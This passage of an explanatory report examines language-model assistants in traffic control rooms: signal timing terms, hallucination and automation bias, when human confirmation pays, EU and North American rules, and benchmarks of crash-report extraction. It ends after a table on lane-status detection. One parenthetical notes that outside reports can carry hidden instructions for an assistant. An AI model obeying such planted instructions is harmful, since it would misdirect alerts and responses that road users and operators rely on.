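# Generative AI Copilots and Supervised Agents in Traffic Control Rooms: Human Confirmation, Errors and Operator Trust

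## How a traffic control room works and what a language model does there

Staff in a traffic control room, which American agencies usually call a traffic management centre, watch a road network, respond to crashes and other incidents, and adjust signals and message signs. Companies, research institutes and some road agencies now connect the software in these rooms, or in the engineering offices that support them, to large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These assistants answer questions about traffic, draft incident reports and public alerts, and propose changes to signal timing. A person usually has to approve their output before it affects anyone on the road. How well this approval works as a safeguard depends a good deal on what else the person is doing at the time.

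### A shift

The operator on shift gets information from several sources at once. FHWA, the US Federal Highway Administration, lists mobile-phone calls to police and 911 dispatchers, closed-circuit cameras and computer-aided dispatch systems among the ways a centre learns of an incident. For congestion, it lists cameras, loop detectors (coils of wire in the pavement that detect the metal of a passing vehicle) and position data from vehicles. Roadside weather stations provide data on the condition of the road surface. Many rooms show the camera pictures on a video wall. *Highway Network Operations*, a reference from PIARC, the world road association, includes video walls among the standard tools.

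Suppose a truck stalls in the right-hand lane of a northbound freeway. A driver phones 911, and the dispatcher's record appears on the operator's screen. The operator turns a camera towards the spot, checks the direction and lane, and opens an entry in the incident log. The operator then calls for a service patrol or a tow truck, posts a warning on the message signs upstream, and may change the signal timing plan on the parallel street, where some of the traffic will go. When the truck has gone, the operator removes the warning and closes the entry.

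Checking is a large part of this work. An operator job advertisement on Monster asks for someone to verify events on camera and log both potential and confirmed ones. *Transportation Management Center (TMC) Operator Performance*, a guide to assessing operators, proposes measures such as whether the operator removed a sign message within the specified time and submitted the correct maintenance ticket. Some messages are not about traffic. Caltrans' *Chapter 110 Transportation Management Centers* (2026), part of the California transport department's operations manual, includes an example of an AMBER Alert, which asks the public to look out for an abducted child. Some centres also run lane-control signals and freeway ramp meters, according to FHWA's freeway handbook.

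Control rooms can also manage city traffic signals. The Los Angeles system covers more than 4,900 signalised intersections, 26,000 vehicle detectors and 590 cameras, according to *Advanced Transportation System and Coordination (ATSAC)*, a fact sheet from the city's transport department, LADOT. The system automatically lengthens and shortens green lights as traffic volumes change. Staff can also adjust the timing remotely, and they program special timing for events at places like Dodger Stadium, where crowds arrive and leave within a short time.

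The signal engineer designs the timing plans from traffic counts and street geometry, and is responsible for giving slow walkers enough time to cross. The operator mostly chooses which stored plan to run and when. FHWA's *Arterial Management Program* lists separate two-day courses for the engineering side, on phasing, calculating timing settings and coordinated systems. The division between the jobs depends in practice on the budget. In the same programme's staffing examples, which are some years old, Atlanta had one engineer, one senior operator and two operators for its signals, while Denver had no dedicated staff for its centre.

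So the person who approves an assistant's signal proposal may not have the expertise to write it. Kyle Nelson, Michigan DOT's information security officer, raised the general problem at a June 2025 meeting of 28 agencies. The National Operations Center of Excellence (NOCoE), a US support body for road operations staff, wrote up the meeting in *Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support TSMO Organizations* (2025). (TSMO, or transportation systems management and operations, means running existing roads better without building new ones.) Nelson wanted an expert in the specific field to do the review, since a cursory look by whoever is nearest amounts to a rubber stamp. Nelson pointed out that bridge engineers would not want IT staff approving a bridge that an AI had designed.

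### One small intersection

An invented example illustrates a few signal terms that recur. Main Street is 70 feet wide, carries traffic at 40 miles per hour, and crosses Oak Street. The intersection has no turn arrows.

A *phase* is a set of movements that get green together, along with the yellow and red that follow. This intersection has two phases, first Main Street in both directions and then Oak Street in both directions. The *cycle* is the time it takes to serve every phase once, say 120 seconds. Each phase's share of the cycle is its *split*, such as 80 seconds for Main Street and 40 for Oak Street.

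Each split includes yellow and all-red time as well as green. The *yellow* has to be long enough for a driver who is too close to stop comfortably. A common American formula takes one second of reaction time plus the approach speed divided by twice a comfortable braking rate. At 40 miles per hour (about 59 feet per second) and a braking rate of 10 feet per second squared, that gives 1 + 59/20, or roughly 4 seconds. The *all-red* time that follows lets the last vehicle clear the junction before anyone else starts. A 20-foot car that must cover 70 feet of junction plus its own length needs about 1.5 seconds, rounded up here to 2. Subtracting these 6 seconds from each split leaves Main Street with 74 seconds of green and Oak Street with 34.

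Pedestrians cross Main Street during Oak Street's green. They typically get a Walk signal for 7 seconds, then a flashing countdown, the *pedestrian clearance*, long enough for someone who has just stepped off the kerb to reach the other side. At the usual design walking speed of 3.5 feet per second, crossing 70 feet takes 20 seconds. Walk and clearance together take 27 seconds, which fits within the 34 seconds available.

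The *offset* sets when an intersection's green begins relative to its neighbours'. If the next signal on Main Street is a third of a mile away, a group of cars at 40 miles per hour takes 30 seconds to get there, so its green should begin 30 seconds later. This only works while both signals run the same cycle. If one signal's cycle is shortened from 120 to 110 seconds, the two drift apart by 10 seconds every cycle, and after three cycles the cars arrive 30 seconds out of step with the green. LADOT explains that Los Angeles holds the green for a late train or bus for up to about a tenth of the cycle, or 12 seconds in 120. Because the cycle length is fixed, those seconds normally come out of another movement's green.

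A *timing plan* is the whole bundle of settings, and a centre stores several: morning peak, night, stadium event.

The *conflict monitor* is a separate device in the roadside signal cabinet. It measures the voltages on the wires to the lamps and compares them with a fixed record of which movements may have green at the same time. If Main Street and Oak Street show green together, the monitor cuts out the controller within about half a second and puts the intersection into flashing red, or flashing yellow for one street and red for the other. The signal normally stays that way until someone resets it. No command from the control room, whether from a person or a program, can override the monitor.

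But this protection is narrow. An assistant might propose to relieve a queue on Main Street by cutting Oak Street's split from 40 seconds to 25. Oak Street's green would fall to 19 seconds, but a pedestrian needs 27. The plan would never show two conflicting greens, so the monitor would not trip. Depending on its settings, the controller may reject the plan, or it may extend the green whenever someone presses the pedestrian button and lose coordination with neighbouring signals. Somebody has to notice the problem before the plan goes in, which takes a bit of arithmetic.

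### What a language model does

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next fragment of text from the text before it. It produces an answer, a summary or computer code by repeating this prediction. The model cannot see the road, so anything it writes about a recent crash has to come from text or, for newer models, images that the surrounding software gives it.

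One way to give the model information is *retrieval*, in which software searches a set of documents for passages relevant to a question and gives the model both the passages and the question. In AASHTO Journal's *AASHTO Survey Reviews Impact of AI on Operations*, John Hibbard, deputy chief engineer at Georgia's transport department, described the obvious use, which is extracting the key information from a badly organised 600-page operating procedure. The Idaho Transportation Department has built a staff chatbot that answers from its manuals and links to the original pages, though it is for employees generally and not for a control room.

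A language model uses other software through *tool calls*. The model outputs a short structured instruction, such as the name of a function and a camera number, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. Engineers at the Southwest Research Institute gave a model such tools inside a state's traffic management software, including one that brings up camera feeds.

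A *hallucination* is output that the model presents as fact but its sources do not support. *Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations*, a survey by Li, Wang and four co-authors (2026), describes two forms that researchers distinguish. The output can contradict the source, as when the ticket has "northbound" and the draft has "southbound", or it can add something the source does not contain, such as an injury nobody reported. Both forms read as fluently as a correct sentence. According to the survey, a traffic message with an error in location, direction, time or priority can change who goes where.

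Retrieval reduces hallucination but does not eliminate it, because the model can still misstate a passage that the search found correctly. An answer can also be wrong without being a hallucination, for example when it accurately repeats an outdated source such as last year's closure procedure.

Questions about live data fail in yet another way. To answer "which detectors on this corridor are reading slow?", an assistant typically turns the question into a database query, runs it and puts the result into words. The query can return the wrong rows without any error message, and the operator then sees an answer that looks just like a correct one. In the comparison that Li and colleagues reproduce, one such system, TP-GPT, answered 80% of 50 test questions flawlessly, against 44% for GPT-4 Turbo alone. Both systems are now old and current models should do better, but queries can still return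 the wrong data unnoticed.

For the truck on the freeway, an assistant could fill in the incident log from the dispatcher's narrative, look up the procedure for a blocked right lane, draft the sign message, and list the stored timing plans for the parallel street. Li and colleagues set out what an independent person or system should check at each of these points. For a query, they should check that the data are current and refer to the right place and time. For an incident, they should check that no critical facts are missing, that the response follows procedure, and that the resources exist. A signal proposal needs checks on minimum times and conflicting movements, and an approved fallback.

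### Copilot, supervised agent, automatic control

Assistants differ in how much they do before a person gets involved. A *copilot* answers, drafts or proposes, but changes nothing. It might draft "RIGHT LANE BLOCKED AHEAD" for a road sign, but the operator posts the message. A *supervised agent* carries out several steps through tool calls while a person approves or watches. It might bring up the camera, open the log entry, draft the sign message and queue a timing plan, then stop for an operator's *confirmation*, which is explicit approval of a specific action before it takes effect.

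Under *autonomous control*, software changes signals and signs without a person approving each change. Traffic engineers have used it for decades, and the Los Angeles system retimes signals by itself all day. Conventional adaptive control of this kind works from detector readings within limits that engineers set in advance, and its range of actions is small and known. A language model accepts free text and can produce nearly anything, including a false statement about a crash, which is a large part of why a person checks its output before it reaches the signs.

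The labels describe a system's authority and give little indication of its quality, so a system that is wrong half the time can still be a copilot. A product with "copilot" in its name may well have tools that let it take action.

### Trust, reliance and automation bias

*Trust* is what a person believes about the assistant, and *reliance* is what the person does with its output. The two can easily differ. An operator can tell an interviewer that the assistant is unreliable and still post its draft unread during the evening rush with three incidents open. Interviews and questionnaires mostly measure trust, but the assistant's effect on traffic depends on reliance.

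*Over-reliance* means accepting the assistant's output when it is wrong and the person could have found that out. Suppose the assistant drafts a message that gives the wrong direction for a truck crash, and the operator posts it. This is over-reliance if a working camera shows the truck on the other carriageway. If the camera is down and the only report of the crash gives the wrong direction, the operator has made a mistake but has not over-relied on the assistant. Many cases of over-reliance come from *automation bias*, the tendency to let a machine's suggestion replace one's own search for information. In this example, the operator would post the draft without turning the camera to check it.

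Li and colleagues warn that confident wording and plausible-looking reasoning can encourage over-reliance where the factual support is weak. They list automation bias among the failures an agency should plan for, alongside wrong locations and missed deadlines.

The problem can be measured with the *error rate*, which is the share of the assistant's outputs that are wrong, and the *catch rate*, which is the share of those wrong outputs that the confirming person stops or corrects. If an assistant drafts 1,000 sign messages, 50 of them are wrong, and operators catch 40, the error rate is 5%, the catch rate is 80%, and ten wrong messages reach the signs. If a better model makes only 20 errors, but operators have got used to good drafts and catch only half, ten wrong messages still reach the signs. These figures are hypothetical, but they show why a vendor's accuracy figure is not enough to judge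 whether the approval step works.

### How far use has got

Li and colleagues searched for work published from January 2023 through August 2026 and graded 127 reports by the setting in which the language model was tested.

| Grade | What the report documents | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| M0 | A design on paper | 3 |
| M1 | A working demonstration, with no measured comparison against a reference | 26 |
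| M2 | A test on stored data or in a simulator, scored against a defined reference | 97 |
| M3 | A live pilot with set bounds | 1 |
| M4 | Sustained routine operation | 0 |

About three-quarters of the reports are graded M2. A careful test at that grade can still leave out everything that makes approval hard in a control room, such as phone calls and simultaneous incidents. The only M3 entry is Traffic-R1, a signal-control model that ran under expert supervision at ten intersections for six weeks. The grade describes only the test setting, not the quality of the results, and the survey records separately how much authority the model had.

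The zero at M4 calls for caution, mainly because an agency that buys a product and switches it on has no particular reason to write a paper about it. Li and colleagues also searched only one index of scholarly works, using English terms, though they added references they already had and made some targeted checks. They used AI to help with the screening. The 127 reports may cover fewer than 127 systems, since several reports may share one experiment.

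Companies already market language-model assistants for traffic management. In March 2026, *UrbanSense Copilot* (Delara, 2026) advertised an assistant for traffic management centres that answers operators' questions from live and historical data, but the announcement names no agency that uses it. The Canadian company Miovision sells Mateo, an agent for analysing a city's signal data. The launch notice, *Miovision announces new GenAI Agent for intelligent mobility* (Highways News), quotes a representative of Coquitlam, British Columbia, one of the test partners, who calls Mateo indispensable. This praise comes from a vendor's announcement and concerns network analysis.

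Caltrans, California's transportation department, is the clearest case of an agency with a system in service. The California Department of Technology's award nomination, *From Hours to Minutes* (2026), describes two generative AI platforms there. Traffic Mobility Insights, in production since August 2025, lets staff ask questions in plain English about data from seven statewide traffic systems and nearly 1,500 policy and operational documents. It returns most answers in under 45 seconds. Road Safety Insights, which followed in November 2025, drafts safety investigation digests. Nearly 60 safety engineers used it to generate 560 digests in its first two weeks. The state says staff review every output before it informs a decision.

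This appears to be routine operation, and the survey's count does not include it. The nomination was written to win a prize, however, so its claims call for some caution. The California Department of Technology estimates that the system avoided 11,200 to 16,800 hours of manual work in those first two weeks, or at least 187 hours per engineer. That is more than an engineer would normally work in two weeks, so most of those digests would not have been written by then without the system, and the figure measures output more than time saved. The 95% accuracy in the nomination refers to detecting delay at detector stations. There is no figure for how often the written answers are wrong or how often a reviewer catches the errors.

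The users described in the nomination are mainly engineers and planners. Traffic Mobility Insights has uses closer to live operations, such as evacuation routes during wildfires and image analysis on more than 3,000 camera feeds, but the nomination does not describe an operator on shift confirming its drafts or commands. *GenAI at Caltrans* (Wheeler, 2025), a set of slides from October 2025 by the department's acting chief data and AI officer, lists dynamic signal phasing among future uses.

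Texas looks similar. Control-room operators in Austin use an AI system that combines live data streams to flag likely crashes, stalled vehicles and debris, but TxDOT's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2026) does not describe it as a language model. The department's language-model tools are for other work. The plan lists more than 940 Microsoft Copilot licences for office work (a later page lists 648 issued and another 300 requested), and chatbots under development for manuals, planning handbooks, specifications and personnel questions. Similarly, a Louisiana Transportation Research Center catalogue of more than 60 AI uses lists incident detection, signal optimisation and real-time traffic management for traffic operations, all of which agencies can do without a language model.

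These agencies are all American except for one Canadian city, and control rooms elsewhere may be further along. Informal use is even harder to detect. At the June 2025 meeting that NOCoE reported, an Iowa engineer described a state directive against AI use that came after transport staff had started trying it. Only two of the 29 poll respondents there described themselves as operations professionals already implementing AI. By May 2026, when 20 agencies and partner organisations met in Sacramento, the discussion had moved from whether to use AI to how to fund, govern and staff it, according to NOCoE's *AI for TSMO Peer Exchange Report* (2026).

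## Deciding which actions a person must confirm

An agency that connects an assistant to its control-room software has to decide which of the assistant's actions a person must approve first. Each approval takes attention from someone who is also watching cameras and answering the phone. If every action needs approval, an operator who clicks through 200 confirmations in a shift may give a dangerous draft no more thought than the rest.

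### Why ask a person at all

The most common reason to require confirmation is that the person knows things the data lack. Li and colleagues point out that sensors often miss local hazards, special events and problems that travellers report. An operator may have just heard from a police officer that a lane will reopen in five minutes, which no database contains yet. But language models can read free-text reports, so each new feed the agency connects removes part of the operator's advantage. The advantage also depends on the person's role and what they are reviewing. An operator reviewing a timing plan calculated from last month's traffic counts probably knows nothing about it that the software doesn't, while a signal engineer might know that the school on the corner has moved its entrance.

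A second reason is that errors can injure people, which justifies a check but not necessarily a human one. Software can compare every proposed green with the time a pedestrian needs to cross, and it does this equally well at any hour. A simple check like this would have rejected the 19-second green for Oak Street. People are more useful for catching mistakes that are hard to define in a rule, such as a plausible, well-formed message about the wrong crash.

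Accountability also affects which actions a person should confirm. Kostyniuk (2025), in *Leveraging AI in Transportation Engineering*, advises engineers to treat AI as a fast, capable junior colleague who lacks context and professional judgement, with the licensed engineer keeping final responsibility. Kostyniuk, a Canadian traffic consultant, tried customised versions of GPT-4o on five tasks. They did well at estimating the traffic a hotel would generate and at answering questions about a city's signal procedures, but badly at visual tasks that had to follow Ontario's traffic manual. The model is long out of date, so those failures are weak evidence about current systems. The point about responsibility doesn't depend on them, since only the engineer can lose a licence.

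Still, a person or organisation can be accountable for a system without approving each of its outputs. The Los Angeles signal system retimes junctions all day, and the city's transport department is accountable for it. A shift manager could likewise be accountable for an assistant's log entries by checking a sample every week.

The last reason to have a person confirm an action is that the law may require it, though as of December 2026 it mostly doesn't for traffic control rooms. The sections on Europe and North America below explain this.

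### Harm and reversal

These reasons matter much more for some actions than for others. The table lists five typical actions from mildest to most serious. The order is a judgement, and an agency could reasonably change it.

| Action | What a mistake can do | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a query | Mislead the operator's next decision | Nothing, unless someone has already acted on the answer |
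| Write a log entry | Send a crew to the wrong place; distort crash records | An edit, and a call to anyone who has read it |
| Post a public alert | Send drivers towards a hazard or off a clear road | Seconds to remove, but drivers who have turned off will not come back |
| Switch to a stored timing plan | Cause long queues, perhaps back onto a freeway | A switch back, then several cycles before coordination returns |
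| Create a new timing plan | Give pedestrians too little time to cross, every day | Restoring the old plan, though an injury may be permanent |

The middle of the table is the most debatable part. An engineer has already vetted the stored plan, so choosing it wrongly usually causes delay, whereas a free-text alert can contain anything. That would be a reason to put the alert lower in the table. But an alert that only adds a location to fixed wording is fairly low-risk, and running the stadium plan on the wrong evening can block half a district.

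How easily an agency can reverse a mistake also depends on how soon someone notices it. A wrong message on a busy freeway sign may prompt a phone call within minutes, but a signal plan that gives pedestrians five seconds too little to cross could run every weekday for a year, because pedestrians who have to hurry seldom call the control room.

The name of an action can also be misleading. In some centres, a log entry automatically feeds the public traveller-information website. An assistant that writes a log entry in one of these centres is publishing an alert, and the agency should treat the entry as one.

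In the few systems with a documented approval step, that step falls near the bottom of this table. Li and colleagues describe TransitTalk, a public-transport prototype in which staff review alerts before publication. In the Traffic-R1 trial, experts had to approve routine signal plans and supervised adjustments during incidents.

### When a review pays for itself

A simple calculation helps with the cases in between. Without a review, the expected loss from each output is the error rate times the average harm of an error. With a review, the agency still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, and it also pays for the review. Subtracting one from the other gives the rule that confirmation pays when

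error rate × catch rate × harm > cost of review

Here "harm" means the average damage caused by a wrong output that gets through, including the work of correcting it later. All the figures below are illustrative.

Suppose 4% of the assistant's log entries contain an error, operators catch 70% of those errors, and an uncaught error costs $20 on average, mostly in staff time to sort it out. Reviewing an entry saves an average of 0.04 × 0.7 × $20 = $0.56. If an operator costs the agency $60 an hour and takes 30 seconds to read the entry, the review costs $0.50, slightly less than it saves. If operators catch only 50% of errors, the saving falls to $0.40 and the agency loses an average of $0.10 per review. The agency might do better to have operators confirm only the location, direction and lanes, and check a sample of the rest.

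Suppose 5% of the assistant's new timing plans contain a serious error. If put into use, one in 100 of those faulty plans would lead to an injury that the agency values at $2 million, which averages $20,000 per faulty plan. Delay to drivers before someone notices the error adds $10,000, bringing the harm to $30,000. A signal engineer who catches 60% of the errors prevents an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × $30,000 = $900 of harm per plan reviewed. The review takes two hours at $100 an hour, so it costs $200. It would break even at a catch rate of about 13%, so it is worth the cost even if the engineer catches far fewer than 60% of the errors.

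However, the rule only compares a review with no review. Suppose an operator glances at the same plan for a minute, which costs $1, and catches 2% of the errors. That prevents $30 of harm, so the glance is worth having under the rule, but its net gain is only $29, compared with $700 for the engineer's review. An agency that asks only whether its approval step is better than none can therefore end up with the less valuable review.

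Automatic checks also affect whether the engineer's review is worth its cost. If software removes four-fifths of the bad plans before the engineer sees them, the error rate falls to 1% and the review prevents only $180 of harm, slightly less than it costs. This assumes the remaining errors are no more harmful and no harder to spot than those the software removed. In practice they might be more harmful and harder to spot, since the software will have removed the obvious ones.

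Requiring confirmation has two drawbacks that are easy to overlook. The first is that it delays urgent actions. If a warning about a wrong-way driver waits 45 seconds for an operator to finish a phone call, a car going 60 miles per hour will have traveled three-quarters of a mile, and the warning will be too late for anyone within that distance. High stakes therefore make late alerts more harmful, as well as wrong ones. The second is that spending time and care on confirming trivial entries may cause operators to miss more errors in the drafts that matter.

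The catch rate is usually the least certain number. Agencies rarely measure it, and experiments in related jobs, covered later, suggest that it varies widely with task and workload.

### European law

The European Union's AI Act allows AI systems it classes as high-risk but attaches its heaviest duties to them. The *provider*, roughly the company that develops the system, must manage and document the risks and design for human oversight. The *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, also has duties. Annex III, which lists the high-risk uses, includes AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic.

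According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system falls under this entry only if it is a safety component and its user is a road authority or traffic-systems operator that a member state has designated as critical under a separate directive on resilience. That could exclude many town control rooms. A designated agency does not have to tell its suppliers that it has been designated, so a vendor may not know whether its customer has this status. The Commission says the agency can address this by requiring compliance in the contract.

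Since the Commission published its draft, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has changed the definition of a safety component. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. Under the amended definition, a component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce dangers to people or property. The preamble excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as user assistance, performance optimisation or convenience. But the definition still also covers components whose failure endangers people or property, and it is unclear how this fits with the preamble's exclusions.

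#### Does a copilot that only drafts count?

Looking up a procedure or drafting a log note is user assistance, which usually falls outside the entry. The Commission also excludes a traffic-analysis platform that offers insights about flow but doesn't directly trigger changes. It includes a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights accordingly.

A copilot that proposes a particular signal change for an operator to approve is somewhere between the two. In the Commission's view, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system's purpose falls within Annex III, so a provider can't avoid the high-risk class just by adding a person. The Act exempts systems that only do narrow procedural or preparatory work, but the Commission doesn't treat a specific recommendation about the case at hand as preparatory. It also judges an agent built from several linked modules as a whole, so splitting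 the work between modules doesn't make the agent exempt.

On this reading, a copilot whose stated purpose includes preventing collisions would be high-risk in a designated agency even if an operator approved every proposal. One intended only to shorten queues would probably not be high-risk, unless its failure could endanger people. Drafting public alerts is harder to classify, because a notice about delays looks like information, while a warning of a stopped truck round a bend has an obvious safety purpose.

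The examples in the Commission's draft guidelines are not very consistent. A system that warns an electricity control room of a likely outage falls outside Annex III, partly because it only adds to the operator's options, but one that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about shutdowns is covered. The covered road examples include a translation tool that helps control-centre staff talk to drivers, though this sounds a lot like user assistance. The draft isn't binding. The final version is scheduled for the end of 2026, according to *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

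An agency that adapts a general-purpose system, such as a chatbot, for a high-risk use can take on the provider's duties. The European Commission determines a system's purpose from its instructions, contracts and sales material, so excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the sales material promotes them.

#### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider has to make it possible for the people in charge of oversight to:

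- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it misbehaves;
- stay aware of their own possible tendency to over-rely on its output, which the article calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it in a safe state.

The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The article doesn't require a person to approve each action beforehand, except that two people must separately verify a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. A signal system could in principle comply if it acts by itself while a trained operator watches and can overrule or stop it. An agency that wants a person to confirm every signal change therefore needs a reason other than the article.

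None of this applies yet. The Omnibus moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems in service before then generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. But if those systems are intended for public authorities, as most in traffic control rooms are, providers and deployers have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

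Some lighter duties already apply to ordinary copilots. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though they don't have to guarantee any particular level. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that the Act's transparency rules have mostly applied since 2 August 2026. Under Article 50, an organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that the text is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. This exemption gives agencies a direct incentive to review public text. The rule would plausibly cover a press notice about a bridge closure, but a three-line message on a road sign is more doubtful.

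### North American law

Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, requires federal agencies to ensure human oversight of "high-impact" AI. This is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. The memorandum doesn't apply directly to most American traffic control rooms, because states and cities run them.

California came closer to a real confirmation rule. Under SB 833, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney, any state agency using AI to operate or manage critical infrastructure would have needed a person to monitor the system in real time and approve each proposed plan or action before it was carried out. The bill's definition of critical infrastructure included transportation systems, so it would have covered Caltrans, though not city control rooms. It also had a large exception, which let an agency review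 the system's actions periodically instead if its oversight staff found prior approval "substantially disruptive". Staff might well have reached that finding for a system that retimes signals every few minutes.

The bill met little open opposition from legislators. It passed the state Senate 37 to 0 in June 2025 and an Assembly committee 15 to 0 that July, according to LegiScan's *CA SB833* (2025). A committee held it on 13 August 2026, six weeks after its main duty was due to begin, according to CalMatters' legislative tracker, *SB 833* (2025). The bill died when the two-year session ended.

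Ontario's Bill 194 became law in November 2024. The government brought the cybersecurity parts into force first, in January 2025, and left the AI duties for later. Those duties also depend on regulations that specify which public bodies and uses they cover. Kostyniuk makes the law sound more immediate than it was by calling it a turning point that mandates disclosure, human oversight and risk frameworks for AI in public services. Kostyniuk also expects those demands to spread to private consultants through procurement. To find out whether an operator must confirm anything, an Ontario road agency has to check the regulations as well as the act.

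### Who takes the blame

A serious objection to confirmation steps is that they can protect the agency and the vendor better than they protect the public. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this problem the *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system similarly takes the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it, even though the operator had little control over what happened.

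For example, an assistant in a control room might propose a new timing plan for eight junctions at half past five, while the operator is dealing with three incidents. The operator has never designed a timing plan, and the screen shows a map, a predicted saving in delay and an "Approve" button. If the operator presses it and a pedestrian is hurt the following week because a crossing time was too short, the system's records will show that a named employee approved the plan.

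Removing the confirmation button could leave road users worse off. If operators catch even a third of wrong alerts, dropping the review increases the number that reach the road by half. This is a reason for confirmation only where people do catch errors, so it doesn't apply to the operator with the eight junctions.

Another reply is that the law can make providers give operators a real chance, as Article 14 attempts to do. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* is sceptical. It describes an uneven split of responsibility between providers and deployers, and argues that focusing on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. The requirement to make people aware of automation bias is also hard to enforce. The criticism of the focus on providers seems right for control rooms, where the agency decides much of the context, such as staffing levels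 and how many incidents one person handles. An operator who knows about automation bias may still have only 20 seconds to decide whether to confirm an action.

The privacy association IAPP reports a similar worry in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. A speaker in the article complains that too many people see human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is overseeing it.

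A better response is to give people responsibility only for decisions they are able to judge. The agency can send new timing plans to a signal engineer and let operators refuse or postpone any proposal without giving a reason. It can also record how long the reviewer had, what evidence was on the screen and how many incidents were open, so that investigators know the conditions of the decision as well as who made it. SB 833 would have placed some of this responsibility on agencies by requiring each one to assess its systems every year and identify any changes needed in oversight.

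The cost rule leads to the same conclusion. If the catch rate is close to zero, the approval prevents almost no harm and mainly produces a record of who clicked. The agency should either give the decision to someone who can check it, or let the software act within fixed limits, with the agency responsible for the result.

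## Drafting incident reports and public alerts, and checking the drafts

An operator on shift can check most of an incident report using the cameras and the phone, but errors can enter the draft at several steps before the operator sees it. A caller, camera or detector supplies the raw information. The assistant extracts facts from it, looks up others and writes the draft, which the operator then reviews and publishes. An early mistake usually remains in the published text because each step relies on the output of the one before.

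### Calls, cameras and detectors

The raw information is often wrong before any software touches it. In the interview study *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), ambulance clinicians compared the path from caller to dispatcher to crew with the children's game of telephone. One of them said dispatchers often get very incorrect information from the start of the call. Those were medical calls, but a driver phoning from a moving car can easily get the road or the direction wrong. If the driver names the wrong side of a freeway, the tow truck has to go on to the next exit and come back. The signs warn people who will never meet the crash, while those approaching it see nothing. An assistant may summarise such a call perfectly, and comparing its draft with the call notes then finds no fault. (Reports from outside can also carry hidden instructions for the assistant, which the section on supervised agents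 covers.)

Models that interpret images also make mistakes about road scenes. *OmniTraffic* (2026) tested 11 of them, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, mostly on simulated traffic scenes. Accuracy was 39% at matching a camera view to a map-like view from above and 56% on questions about timing and sequence. Ten people with no traffic expertise did better overall, though newer models may have closed some of this gap. An assistant needs both skills to work out which lane a camera is showing and what happened first.

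A model can also put a crash at the wrong time. According to *Zero-Shot Traffic Accident Detection via a Coarse-to-Fine VLM-Tracking Pipeline* (2026), a model with low confidence tends to place the crash at the midpoint of the clip, whatever the video shows. In a ten-minute recording, the time could be off by almost five minutes, and a second report of the same crash might then look like a separate crash. The paper's benchmark combines the time, location and type of crash into a single score with a maximum of 1. *Two-Pass Zero-Shot Temporal-Spatial Grounding of Rare Traffic Events in Surveillance Video* (2026) reached 0.539 on it.

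The usual problem with detectors is old information. If a feed freezes, the last valid speed reading may stay in the database, so the assistant describes a queue that cleared twenty minutes ago as though it were still there. Drivers then leave a clear freeway for a crowded side street. Missing a queue that has just formed is worse, because fast traffic may run into the back of it.

### Extracting the facts

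The assistant next has to turn free text or a picture into fixed fields such as direction, lanes and injuries. Bharati, Khatri and Bharati (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding*, tested this on police narratives of fatal crashes in Arkansas. Six models, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, filled in six fields: collision type, pedestrian or cyclist involvement, intersection type, work zone, road surface and light. The researchers compared the answers with the official codes for 4,194 crashes.

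The models could answer "unknown", and did so for 57% to 75% of the values. When they gave a code, it matched the official one 88% to 95% of the time. They almost always answered "unknown" for light and road surface, which may be reasonable, since the narratives averaged only 35 words. A crude program that searched for words like "sideswipe" and "head-on" did about as well as the best model on a measure that corrects for chance agreement.

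Some of the disagreements would matter on the road. For example, the GPT-5.5 version with the highest agreement coded 18% of angle crashes, in which one vehicle hits another from the side, as head-on. In 1.7% of crashes, all six models gave the same collision type but the official record gave a different one. The record could be wrong, but the models could also have made the same mistake, so a second model's agreement doesn't prove that a draft is right.

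The test has two weaknesses. Nobody independently verified the official codes, and the researchers uploaded a year of narratives at a time, about 500, to ordinary chat interfaces. A control-room assistant would normally get one report at a time and might do better.

The high share of unknowns is useful to an operator because it shows which fields to fill in from the camera. But an agency can lose this benefit if its incident form requires a value in every field, because the assistant then has to guess, and the guess looks like any other entry.

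Reports often get an incident's severity wrong because the number of deaths or injuries is wrong. *A Domain-Adapted Pipeline for Structured Information Extraction from Police Incident Announcements* (2025) extracted figures from police posts on social media. A small model trained further for this task got 96% of death counts and 94% of injury counts exactly right. Much larger models are now available and may well do better. When a report misses an injury, the control room may send a service patrol and no ambulance. A report of an injury that didn't happen can send an ambulance to a minor collision while another caller waits.

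#### Lane status

Some of the worst results have been for lane status. *Multi-Agent AI Framework for Road Situation Detection and C-ITS Message Generation* (Tong, Solmaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns highway camera images into standard warnings for connected cars. The team tested it with two Google models on 103 images from Chinese highway videos.

| What they measured | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
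|---|---|---|
| Message in a valid format | 100% | 100% |
| Real hazards detected | 100% | 100% |
| False alarms, of 50 images with no hazard | 4 | 10 |
| Correct cause of the hazard | 78% | 71% |
| Correct number of lanes | 56% | 62% |
| Correct lane status | 48% | 45% |

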